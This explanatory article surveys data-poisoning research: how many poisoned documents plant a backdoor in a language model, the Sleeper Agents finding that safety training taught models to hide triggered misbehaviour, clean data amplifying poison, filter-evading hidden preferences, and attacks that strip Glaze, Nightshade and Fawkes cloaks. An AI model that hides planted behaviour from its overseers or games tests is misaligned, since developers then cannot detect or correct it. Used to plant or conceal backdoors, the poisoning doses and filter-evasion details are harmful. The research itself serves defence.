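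Developers could instead restrict who can use the most capable models, but that works only if attackers can't get a similar model elsewhere. In Wang and colleagues' test without defences, Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 13 of the 15 applications and GLM-5.3, from a Chinese developer, exploited 11. Withdrawing a tool after its release helps even less. ARTEX's author took it down in October 2026 after people abused it, but Roh and colleagues still had a copy to test, and the criminals using it presumably kept theirs.

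## How much poisoned data does it take to change a model, and does clean data wash it out?

Poisoned training data changes the model itself, whereas decoys on a network mislead an attacker only while he is looking at them. Diluting the poison with clean text protects a model against some kinds of poisoning. For others, the outcome depends on the number of bad documents, and the amount of clean text makes almost no difference. In a few recent experiments, adding clean data made the poison work.

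### General damage and backdoors

Someone who poisons a model may want to make it worse in general, so that it writes badly or gets more facts wrong, which is the aim of some protest campaigns against AI companies. Or they may want to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger.

General damage to a model depends mostly on what share of its training data is poisoned. Suppose 1,000 training documents correctly say that a river rises in one lake, and an attacker adds 250 that name a different lake. A model trained to predict the next word will assign the wrong lake a probability of about 20%. If the developer adds another 100,000 correct documents, that probability falls to about 0.25%. An attacker who wants to spoil the model on every subject therefore needs enough poisoned text to rival the clean text on all of them.

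A backdoor can avoid this competition. If the trigger is an invented phrase, it appears nowhere in the clean text, so the attacker wrote every training passage that contains it. Adding more clean text doesn't change that. The attacker only needs enough examples for the model to learn the link between the phrase and the intended behavior. Nightshade, a tool for poisoning image generators, falls somewhere between these cases because it targets one subject at a time, such as dogs.

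### About 250 documents

Earlier studies usually measured poisoned data as a share of the training data. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments described next.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the poisoned share of the training data is what matters. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, so the clean data ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or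 500 poisoned documents at random into the clean data and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. A model with the backdoor should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. To measure this, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

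With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the outcome had depended on the poisoned share of the training text, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to do to the largest model what 250 did to the smallest.

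Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The trigger was supposed to make it switch from English to German. They resumed its pretraining from a saved halfway point and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Again, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, when a single training step contained many poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the new behaviour.

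The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. On OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the German backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the data included between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The share needed was 5% to 9% of the small dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the large one.

Ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the poison. On eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned copy of Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean copy.

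These experiments have important limits. Making a model produce gibberish is only a nuisance, and a more complicated behaviour, such as an agent sabotaging its user's work only in certain circumstances, may take many more examples. Souly and colleagues also put the poison directly into the training data, whereas a developer's quality filters would probably remove many web pages that end in random tokens. Their largest training run used 260 billion tokens, while Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion, so applying the constant number of poisoned examples to today's models is an extrapolation. Above all, they didn't show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the realistic fine-tuning that every commercial model goes through.

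### False medical claims

Unlike a gibberish backdoor, which affects only people who type the trigger, a false claim about a medicine can affect anyone who asks about it. Alber and colleagues (2025) studied this risk with neurosurgeon Eric Oermann's team at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*.

The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation increased its harmful answers by 4.8% on prompts designed to provoke them. The model's scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change.

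The effect is small, but so was the dose. 0.001% of a 260-billion-token dataset would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as much as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The figure doesn't show whether the same false articles would do as much damage in a larger dataset. By the reasoning about the river, that should depend on how much accurate text about the same subject the larger dataset contains. The study's supplement lists how often medical terms appear in The Pile, a public collection of training text. Terms for depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. Dilution could plausibly help if developers added accurate text about the rarely mentioned medicines instead of more text in general.

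Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as diseases and drugs. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. It works whatever the model learned, but only on facts that the database covers. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, calls the alternative of having experts screen whole datasets impractical and prohibitively expensive.

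### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Clean data might still help if the model trains on it after the poisoned data, since models forget. How quickly they forget seems to depend on what the later training contains.

General clean data removes backdoors slowly. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text alone, the German backdoor weakened gradually, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. After they then trained it on 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor almost never worked.

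Examples that contradict the planted behaviour work much faster. When Souly and colleagues trained a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers, the German backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. With 2,000 such examples, Pythia's rate fell almost to zero. The examples didn't need to contain the trigger, which is encouraging because a developer wouldn't know it. But the researchers did know which behaviour to train against. Developers sometimes know this too, since ordinary safety training already teaches models to refuse harmful requests. That may be why, in Zhang and colleagues' study, backdoors for unlocking harmful answers mostly disappeared in later training, while a gibberish backdoor survived.

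The best-known evidence on the other side is *Sleeper Agents*, listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* under January 2024. Anthropic's researchers trained models to misbehave on a trigger, for example by writing malicious code, and then put them through safety training. The backdoors persisted, especially in the larger models, as The Decoder reports in *AI safety alignment can make language models more deceptive*. Adversarial training, which means provoking bad behaviour and then correcting it, taught the models to hide it better. The researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning and had full control of the process, so the result is better evidence of how persistent a backdoor can be than of how easily an outsider could plant one. Souly and colleagues used smaller models and a gentler method of planting backdoors, and they describe the evidence on persistence as inconclusive.

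Passing a standard test after clean training also doesn't prove that the problem is gone. Models that learn one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes become misaligned more broadly, showing harmful values on unrelated subjects. According to a research digest, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026), developers can suppress this on standard tests by mixing in ordinary data, or by later training the model to be helpful and harmless. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the misalignment came back when a prompt resembled the original training data, so the clean data had only narrowed the circumstances in which the models misbehaved.

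### When clean data makes the poison work

Some poisoned data has no visible effect until someone adds clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) named this after homeopathy, the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Their main experiment builds on an earlier finding, reported by Anthropic, that a "teacher" model that prefers owls can pass this preference to a "student" model through lists of numbers, if both started as copies of the same model. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. The same model, without the German instruction, also wrote 100,000 lists for users with other names or no name.

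They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model and asked them ordinary questions, such as a request for a short story. A student trained only on Michael's 5,000 lists never answered in German. A student trained on the same lists plus the 100,000 clean ones answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. A student trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps answered only in English, so longer training wasn't the cause. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of replies.

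The effect also appeared without a teacher model and outside language models:

| What the student learned to do on the trigger | Poisoned data only | With matching clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Speak like somebody from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Give misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misread a handwritten digit as a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

For the 19th-century result, the poisoned examples were 600 answers with obsolete bird names, and the clean examples used names that are still current. An AI judge scored this experiment leniently, so the true rates may be lower. For the digits, the trigger was a white patch in the corner of the image, and the researchers tested it on digits that had never carried the patch in training.

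The misalignment result matters most for safety. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the stated test of success instead of doing its task properly. Each came with an inoculation prompt, an instruction that openly asks for this behaviour. Developers use such prompts hoping that a model will link the bad behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal instruction.

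The student trained on poisoned examples alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only a fifth of the examples were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%. Both training sets had 970 examples, so the more misaligned student had seen about 194 poisoned examples rather than 970. Under the normal instruction, the rate stayed at 4.5%. The absolute rise is modest, and Clarke and colleagues reported each run at its worst point during training. Still, a developer who tested the poisoned examples by themselves would have seen almost no effect.

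### Why contrast helps the model learn a trigger

Suppose a man gets a headache after every dinner at one restaurant, where he always drinks red wine. He blames the restaurant and keeps drinking wine at home. Then he eats there fifty times without wine and feels fine. He concludes that the wine was to blame, and now he expects a headache from a glass at home.

The student faces a similar problem. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears with the task of continuing a list of numbers, so the student can link German to either. The task makes up most of the prompt and the name very little, so linking German to the task takes a smaller change in the student. When somebody later asks for a story, the student answers in English because there is no list of numbers. Clean lists break the link between German and the task, so the student can link German only to the name.

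Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model, a formula that divides the credit for an outcome among several possible causes. Let P be the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones. The student then shows this fraction of the planted trait on ordinary prompts that contain the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

Here q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The student tends to stay close to the original model, and a and c represent this tendency as numbers of imaginary examples in which the task alone (a) or the trigger alone (c) appears without the trait. Because the name is such a small part of the prompt, c is much larger than a. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration.

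With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, c/P is 0.3 and c/a is 30, so L is 1/31.3, or about 0.03. With 100,000 matching clean examples, the last term shrinks from 30 to 0.015, and L is 1/1.315, or about 0.76. The formula gives these values for other mixtures:

| Poisoned examples | Matching clean examples | L |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.37 |
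| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.06 |

The formula may also help explain Souly and colleagues' result. Once there is plenty of matching clean data, the last term is close to zero and L depends almost entirely on P, the number of poisoned examples. Pretraining text contains a huge amount of ordinary writing without the trigger, so doubling that writing should change L very little. This is a guess, since Clarke and colleagues built the formula for fine-tuning and didn't test pretraining.

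It also suggests that clean examples containing the trigger but not the trait would weaken a backdoor, because they add to c. With 10,000 of them, c rises from 1,500 to 11,500 and L falls from 0.76 to about 0.29. A developer who knew the trigger could write such examples, but could also just search for the phrase and delete the documents that contain it.

The formula is only approximate. It predicts that poison without clean data should never work, but Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone. The formula also leaves out the details of the training method, and with a simpler training algorithm, Gemma never learned to answer Michael in German.

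### What the clean data has to look like

Clean data strengthened the poison only when the poisoned examples had a feature that the clean ones lacked. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all examples, the German replies disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment.

With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B started to learn the backdoor only at about 500 poisoned ones. Adding clean data eventually diluted the poison, lowering the rate again once the average training step included less than one poisoned example.

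Most importantly, the clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones. When Clarke and colleagues swapped all the clean number lists for Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, the student never answered in German. When they swapped half of the lists, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on which model had written the general answers. The misalignment experiment showed the same tendency. With a fifth of the examples poisoned, misaligned answers made up:

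- 15.7% with clean answers to similar tasks
- 9.7% with Alpaca
- 8.8% with programming instructions
- 7.6% with science and logic questions
- 6.0% with arithmetic problems

The arithmetic problems gave about the same result as no clean data, which was 6.7%. So a large amount of unrelated clean data is less likely to strengthen a backdoor than a matched set, even though a careful developer might choose matched examples.

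These experiments used two small language models and one tiny image classifier, all with poison the researchers had made. Other studies have found that clean data weakens poison. Clarke and colleagues cite one in which a backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the human feedback used in training was poisoned. In another study, a trait mostly failed to pass through number lists once a quarter of them came from a model without the trait. Developers need to check for homeopathic learning as an exception to dilution, but nobody has yet shown how common it is in real training data.

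### Screening the data first

If the number of poisoned documents decides whether a backdoor works, removing some of them helps, while adding clean ones doesn't. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor and 100 were not, so a filter that caught 60% of the 250 would have stopped the attack. Training on twenty times as much clean text did not stop it.

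Some filters do far better than that. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao et al., 2026) describes one for collections of images with captions. It looks for signs that a group of examples is pushing a model in the same direction, such as a phrase that recurs with unrelated pictures. Across 19 kinds of attack, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples, along with 5.4% of the clean ones. If a text filter worked as well, only four of 250 poisoned documents would remain, and an attacker would need to plant more than 15,000 to have 250 left. But the image-caption filter missed some attacks that Li and colleagues designed to evade it, and it removed data from collections that contained no poison.

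Poison that looks harmless is harder to screen out. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, created fine-tuning data that gave models a hidden preference for a chosen subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. The examples were short answers to everyday questions, and the researchers had removed any that visibly favoured the subject. The main filters flagged less than 6% of them. Even an AI judge that had been given the attack's exact method and target couldn't stop it. GPT-4.1 trained on data screened by this judge named Catholicism in 66% of its answers to questions about its favourite things, compared with 64% when the researchers had instead removed a tenth of the data at random. Having another model reword every answer lowered the figure, but only to 44%.

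In this attack, unlike Souly and colleagues' backdoors, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. This fits an attack that changes the model generally, because without a trigger every ordinary answer pulls the model back towards its usual opinions. It also limits the threat, because most of the tests used datasets made up entirely of poisoned examples, so the attacker would have to supply much of a developer's fine-tuning data. That is unlikely for somebody who can only publish web pages, but possible for a contractor who writes training examples or the maker of a popular public dataset.

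Developers can also question the model after training. Draganov and colleagues found that direct questions, such as what the model liked best, raised suspicion about their poisoned models every time, but also about a clean model 30% of the time. That false alarm rate would be a problem for a developer who trains many models. The questions worked much less well when the poisoned model showed its fondness for Catholicism only in response to prompts mentioning Ronald Reagan, since an auditor has little reason to bring him up.

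## Do cloaking tools protect artists' styles and people's faces?

Some people poison their pictures before publishing them, so that any model trained on the pictures learns the wrong thing. The best-known tools come from a team at the University of Chicago. Each adds a cloak, a small change that people hardly notice but that misleads the model. Fawkes, released in 2020, cloaks photos of faces against face recognition. Glaze, released in 2023, cloaks artworks to stop image generators from learning the artist's style, and a companion tool, Nightshade, tries to damage the generators themselves. Glaze and Nightshade had almost nine million downloads between them by June 2025, according to the University of Cambridge. All three tools worked in their makers' tests, but other researchers have since found ways to defeat them.

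### How Glaze hides a style

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from captioned pictures, mostly collected from the web. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion, fine-tune it on one artist's work and generate new pictures in her style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) calls this style mimicry. It takes as few as 20 of her pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

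Artists could avoid this by taking their work offline, but many find clients by posting it online. Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists. More than 95% of the artists posted their work online, and 53% of those had already cut back on posting or expected to. Of that group, 55% thought that a smaller online presence would significantly affect their careers.

Glaze relies on the feature extractor, the part of a generator that turns a picture into a list of numbers. The numbers describe what the picture shows and where things are, as well as its colours and style. Pictures with similar numbers are close together in what researchers call feature space. Glaze works in three steps:

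1. It chooses a decoy style, such as that of a famous painter. It measures how far each candidate is from the artist's own style in feature space, and picks at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance. If the decoy were too similar, a model that learned it would still produce convincing imitations.
2. It makes a copy of the artwork in the decoy style, with the same subject and layout. The artist never publishes this copy.
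3. It searches for a small change to the original that brings its numbers as close as possible to the copy's.

Shan and colleagues write the search as

minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))) subject to |δ| < p

x is the original artwork and δ is the cloak, so the artist posts x + δ. T is the decoy style, Ω(x, T) is the copy of x in that style, and Φ is the feature extractor. Dist is the distance between two lists of numbers. |δ| is how visible the cloak is, scored by a program that estimates how different two pictures look to people, and p is the limit on that score.

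To run the search, Glaze combines the two demands into a single quantity and adjusts the cloak 500 times to make it smaller:

‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α × max(visibility of δ − p, 0)

The second term is zero as long as the cloak stays within the limit. Beyond the limit it grows, and α sets how steeply.

The copy in step 2 helps Glaze concentrate the small visible change it can make on style. Suppose that feature space had only two numbers, one for subject and one for style, and a charcoal portrait sat at (5, 2). Its copy in the decoy style might sit at (5, 9). The search then has to change only the style number, and might get the portrait to (5, 6) before the cloak becomes too visible. If Glaze aimed at an unrelated painting at (1, 9), it would use part of the cloak to make the portrait look like a different subject, which does nothing to hide the style.

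### How well it worked for artists

For the main test, Shan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the work of four living artists and 195 historical ones, with and without cloaks. For 13 of these, artists then compared four imitations at a time with four originals and rated how well the protection had worked. The table shows how many rated it successful or very successful.

| What the imitator had | Rated successful |
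|---|---|
| Uncloaked art | 4.6% |
| Cloaked art | 93.3% |
| Art of which only a quarter was cloaked | 87.2% |
| Cloaked art, put through the strongest image clean-up tested | at least 85.3% |

At the visibility limit used in these tests, 92% of the artists said they would post the cloaked version of a picture instead of the original. A third would have accepted a cloak that anyone could see.

The raters came through professional artists' networks, and 88% wanted to use Glaze, so they may have been more likely than an ordinary client to notice that an imitation had failed. Several said they could spot differences that the public would probably miss. Shan and colleagues warned from the start that a later technique might defeat Glaze and expose art that it had already cloaked.

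### Nightshade attacks a word

Glaze is meant to stop someone who fine-tunes a model on one artist's work. Nightshade targets developers who train the base model on pictures taken from the web. It uses a similar search, but alters how a model represents a picture's subject instead of its style. For example, an artist might post a painting of a dog, captioned as a dog, that has the feature-space values of a cat. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures will start to draw cats when people ask for dogs.

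Stable Diffusion's training data contains billions of pictures, but only a small number of them go with any one word. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nightshade* that this makes it possible to attack a word with few poisoned pictures. In their tests, about 100 were enough to control what Stable Diffusion XL, the newest version at the time, drew for a word. The damage also spread to related words, and attacking many separate words at once made the model worse at drawing anything.

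Nightshade needed poisoned pictures equal to about 2% of the clean pictures of the same subject. At that rate, a subject with 5,000 clean pictures would take about 100 poisoned ones, and a subject with 500,000 would take about 10,000. The text backdoors, by contrast, needed about 250 documents regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. A developer could in principle dilute poisoned pictures of dogs by adding clean pictures of dogs, but not by adding clean pictures of other subjects.

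Shan and colleagues trained the models themselves, so their tests measured the effect of poisoned pictures already in the training data, but not how many such pictures would get past a developer's filters.

### Ordinary tools weaken the cloaks

The first published attack on Glaze, IMPRESS (2023), alters a cloaked picture until the generator's own software handles it like an uncloaked one. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), the Chicago team behind Glaze, tested the attack using its inventors' code. They found that it blurred pictures and worked much less well on living artists' styles than on those of Monet or Van Gogh, which Stable Diffusion had already learned. They supported this with examples instead of a survey of judges. They also rejected an automatic measure of success that IMPRESS relied on, though their own Glaze paper had used a similar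 measure as a supplement.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, answered these objections by using human judges and a mix of artists. They cloaked 18 pictures by each of five historical and five living artists, using Glaze or a similar tool (Mist or Anti-DreamBooth). They then cleaned the pictures with widely available software, most of it older than the cloaking tools, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them.

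Online workers compared pairs of pictures, one from a model trained on cloaked art that had been cleaned and one from a model trained on art that had never been cloaked. They chose the better picture, or the one closer to the artist's style. They would choose the picture from the cleaned art half the time if the cloak had no effect left, and almost never if it still worked perfectly. With the best cleaning method, they chose it more than 40% of the time for the median artist, whichever of the three tools had been used. The rate was about the same for living artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%), which answers the Chicago team's main objection to IMPRESS.

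Glaze also did poorly when nobody tried to remove it. Artists can't control which fine-tuning program an imitator uses, and when Hönig and colleagues used a standard one that differed slightly from the one in the Glaze tests, judges preferred 30% of the resulting pictures to those from uncloaked art. Hönig's team calculated that the original Glaze results implied a rate of at most 10%.

Most of the judges were not artists, because most artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to help expose weaknesses in a tool they relied on. Clients aren't usually artists either, so lay judges' opinions may be a reasonable guide to whether artists would lose commissions. Ten artists is a small sample, though. The cloaks protected some of them much better than others, and an artist can't check which group she is in.

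Newer versions of Glaze haven't settled whether it works. Glaze 2.0 came out after the survey had ended, and Hönig and colleagues found it similarly ineffective. They told the Chicago team about the attack before publishing it, and the team responded with version 2.1. In a reply on Glaze's website, the team accepted that the attack had a significant effect on version 1, but argued that it also destroys detail by replacing much of the picture with model-generated content. On this argument, removing more of the cloak leaves less of the artist's own brushwork to copy. The team said that this does the most damage to textured paintings and faces, and that smooth, flat-coloured styles such as cartoons remain more exposed. It also said that the attackers' code gave better pictures than the team's own first attempt to reproduce the method.

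The two sides disagree more deeply about whether to offer a tool that may fail. Hönig and colleagues think it can leave artists worse off, because some will post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The Chicago team compares Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which are worth having although criminals sometimes get past them. If an artist would post her work anyway, an imperfect cloak probably does her little harm beyond some loss of image quality. Hönig and colleagues have the better argument about artists who post only because they trust Glaze.

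### Learning the cloak from the tool that makes it

The Chicago team keeps Glaze's code secret to make attacks harder. Two later attacks didn't need the code, because anyone can run a picture through the tool and see the result.

*BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an imitator has a few uncloaked pictures by the artist, perhaps old posts or photos taken at a gallery. The imitator puts them through the cloaking tool and trains a small model on the before-and-after pairs to reverse the change. That model can then strip the cloak from pictures it wasn't trained on. With only five or ten uncloaked paintings by the artist Stas Voloshin, who gave his consent, the method removed the cloaks of Glaze 2.1 and Mist from 20 of his other paintings. The evidence for this is example pictures from one artist, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

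In a test on photos of 100 people from a face dataset, a model trained on uncloaked photos named the right person 87.8% of the time. Three kinds of cloak cut this to between 1.7% and 3.2%. After BridgePure learned from 500 pairs, accuracy returned to between 82.5% and 87.8%.

Uncloaked pictures therefore do more harm than the Glaze tests suggested. In those tests, an imitator mixed them with cloaked ones, which is a form of dilution, and most artists still thought the protection worked. BridgePure instead compares pictures before and after cloaking to work out what the cloak looks like. In a test on small photos of objects and animals, 500 of these before-and-after pairs undid the protection better than adding 4,000 uncloaked pictures. Wang and colleagues suggest that cloaking services should check that people own the pictures they upload. That would help only if people couldn't run the tool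 at home, as they can with Glaze.

LightShed removes cloaks without needing any of the artist's uncloaked work. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a model on pictures that they had cloaked with the public tools. The model learns to separate the cloak from the picture, then subtracts it. In their tests, it recognised 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on clean ones. It also works on Glaze and other tools, and a single model can recognise several kinds of cloak. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), this works because cloaks are more regular than the pictures they are added to. The paper therefore suggests trying less regular cloaks.

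If LightShed did as well on pictures from the web, it would miss about two in every 10,000 Nightshade pictures, so artists would have to post around 500,000 to get 100 into a training set. Foerster and colleagues share their code only with researchers who ask for it, but a large developer could probably build a similar tool.

Glaze's list of known attacks includes IMPRESS and the attack by Hönig and colleagues, but not LightShed. The version 2.2 announcement on Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* mentions support for newer graphics cards but no new defence.

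### Why a cloak can't be updated

The comparison with virus scanners no longer holds once somebody has copied a picture. A scanner that misses a virus can get an update and protect the computer from then on. An artist can cloak her picture again and replace it on her website, but she can't change the copy that a developer downloaded last year.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) analysed this problem in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, using Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey. People cloak the photos they post with these tools so that a company that trains a face recognition model on them will fail to recognise the same people in uncloaked photos, such as security camera stills.

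Once a company has downloaded a user's cloaked photo, she can't change the cloak on that copy, but the company can change its training method at any time. If next year's method works despite this year's cloaks, the company can apply it to all the photos it already has. It doesn't need to defeat newer cloaks, because an adult's face changes slowly and the old photos are good enough.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this with more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. One celebrity at a time played the user and cloaked all of his or her online photos. A standard model wrongly identified an uncloaked person 8% of the time and a cloaked one 55% to 77% of the time, so the tools did work against the models they were built for. They then tried two ways of beating them:

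- They trained a model on cloaked and uncloaked photos of other people, so that it learned to ignore the cloaks. Its error rate for cloaked users was no higher than for anyone else.
- They used newer models that had nothing to do with cloaks. Fawkes, from July 2020, failed against a model released in March 2021. LowKey, from January 2021, failed against one built on CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released the same month.

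An updated version of Fawkes raised the error rate to 100% on one model it was designed to fool. But when half of a person's photos had the old cloak and half had the new one, the error rate on that model was only 6%, so the 500,000 people who had downloaded the original version couldn't regain their privacy by upgrading. A single uncloaked photo among the cloaked ones also undid much of the protection, and most people already have uncloaked photos online, often posted by friends.

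It is hard to protect a photo against every future method. If there were a one in five chance each year that somebody would find a way around a particular cloak, the cloak would have about an 11% chance of lasting ten years. The real yearly chance seems to be higher than one in five, given how quickly Fawkes, LowKey and the early versions of Glaze failed. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) makes the same point about pictures in general, that the defender gets only one attempt.

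Timing matters somewhat less for artists, because styles change more than faces do. In the Glaze survey, more than 81% of artists said their style had changed over their career, and half of that group were less worried about people copying their old styles. A cloak that lasts two years could protect an illustrator's current style while clients are paying for it, much as decoys on KaZaA only had to work while a song was selling. The cloak does little for an established artist whose style has settled and whose pictures were in training collections before Glaze existed.

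For faces, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that only legislation could help, and some has followed. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photos from the internet. In the United States, Clearview AI, which had collected billions of such photos, agreed in a 2022 settlement to stop selling access to its database to most private companies, though it could still sell to the police. European regulators have also fined Clearview, which denies that their rules apply to it. Laws like these can cover photos that a company already holds, which cloaking cannot protect.

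### Can cloaks make unlicensed art too expensive?

The Chicago team's stated goal for Nightshade, quoted by DailyAI, is "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" until paying artists becomes a realistic alternative. The team doesn't claim that the tool will ruin image generators. Ben Zhao, one of the team's leaders, compared using it to putting hot sauce in your lunch to stop a colleague stealing it from the office fridge, according to The Week's *Nightshade*.

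This argument only requires that removing a cloak cost more than a licence, not that removal be impossible. Suppose that finding and cleaning a cloaked picture costs a hundredth of a cent in computing. Checking a billion pictures would then cost $100,000, about a sixth of what it cost to train Stable Diffusion. Licensing them at a dollar each would cost a billion dollars. The hundredth of a cent is a guess, but the true cost would have to be more than 10,000 times higher for licensing to be cheaper.

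Developers who can't clean a suspicious picture might throw it away. Shan and colleagues count this as a success for Nightshade, since the artist wanted to keep her work out of the training data. The cloak then acts as a "do not train" label that developers have a selfish reason to respect. LightShed weakens this argument because it makes the picture usable again. Developers who lack such a tool or don't bother to check still run a risk, so Nightshade may deter small or careless developers more than the large ones that artists mostly complain about. The tests measured damage to models, not whether any company would change its behaviour.

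### Blocking, opting out, licensing and suing

Artists can also try to keep their work from developers, or make developers pay for it. The simplest method is a file called robots.txt, in which a website lists the crawlers it doesn't want. Crawlers can ignore it, and the Nightshade paper gives this as a reason for poisoning. Some websites refuse requests from AI crawlers. Cloudflare began doing this by default for new customers in July 2025, which spared small sites the work of setting it up. Blocking stops crawlers that identify themselves, but one that poses as an ordinary visitor may get through. Artists who post on a social network depend on what the network decides, and blocking doesn't remove pictures that somebody has already collected.

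Opt-outs have the same weakness. Some art websites let artists mark their work as off limits for training, but an artist can rarely find out whether a developer complied. A rule about what a generator may produce is easier to check. After ChatGPT users made many pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli in March 2025, OpenAI blocked some requests for the styles of living artists. Anyone can test such a rule by typing a request, and it works even if the model has already been trained on the artist's pictures. But it covers only OpenAI's own products, not models that people fine-tune at home. According to LightShed's project page, such safeguards also aren't foolproof.

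AI developers have mainly licensed training data from companies that own large collections. In 2023, Shutterstock, which sells stock photos, extended its agreement to supply OpenAI with training data by six years. It pays its contributors from a fund. Many artists would welcome something similar. One artist in the Glaze survey said they would have "no problem" with AI art if developers asked permission and paid. But an illustrator with 200 pictures has little bargaining power with a developer that wants hundreds of millions.

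Lawsuits have produced the largest payments, though not for artists' styles. Copyright protects particular works, not styles, so an artist can't easily sue over a new picture that looks like hers. Disney and Universal had a stronger case when they sued the image company Midjourney in June 2025, because they could point to copies of their own characters. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial, and in November 2025 the court rejected most of the rest, though it found that some generated pictures had infringed Getty's trademarks. In the United States, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. That case was about Anthropic downloading the books from pirate libraries, and the judge had already ruled that the training itself was lawful.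 An artist whose pictures a crawler took from a public web page can't count on the same result.

Cloaks might eventually help artists in court. American copyright law prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to a protected work. In their reply to IMPRESS, Shan and colleagues suggest that Glaze might count as such a measure, and that using it probably amounts to an explicit opt-out. If a court agreed, removing a cloak could be illegal, however easy it was. But anyone who visits a web page can see the cloaked pictures on it, so a court may decide that cloaks don't control access. Even so, a developer that ran cloak-removing software on millions of pictures would struggle to argue that it hadn't known the artists objected.

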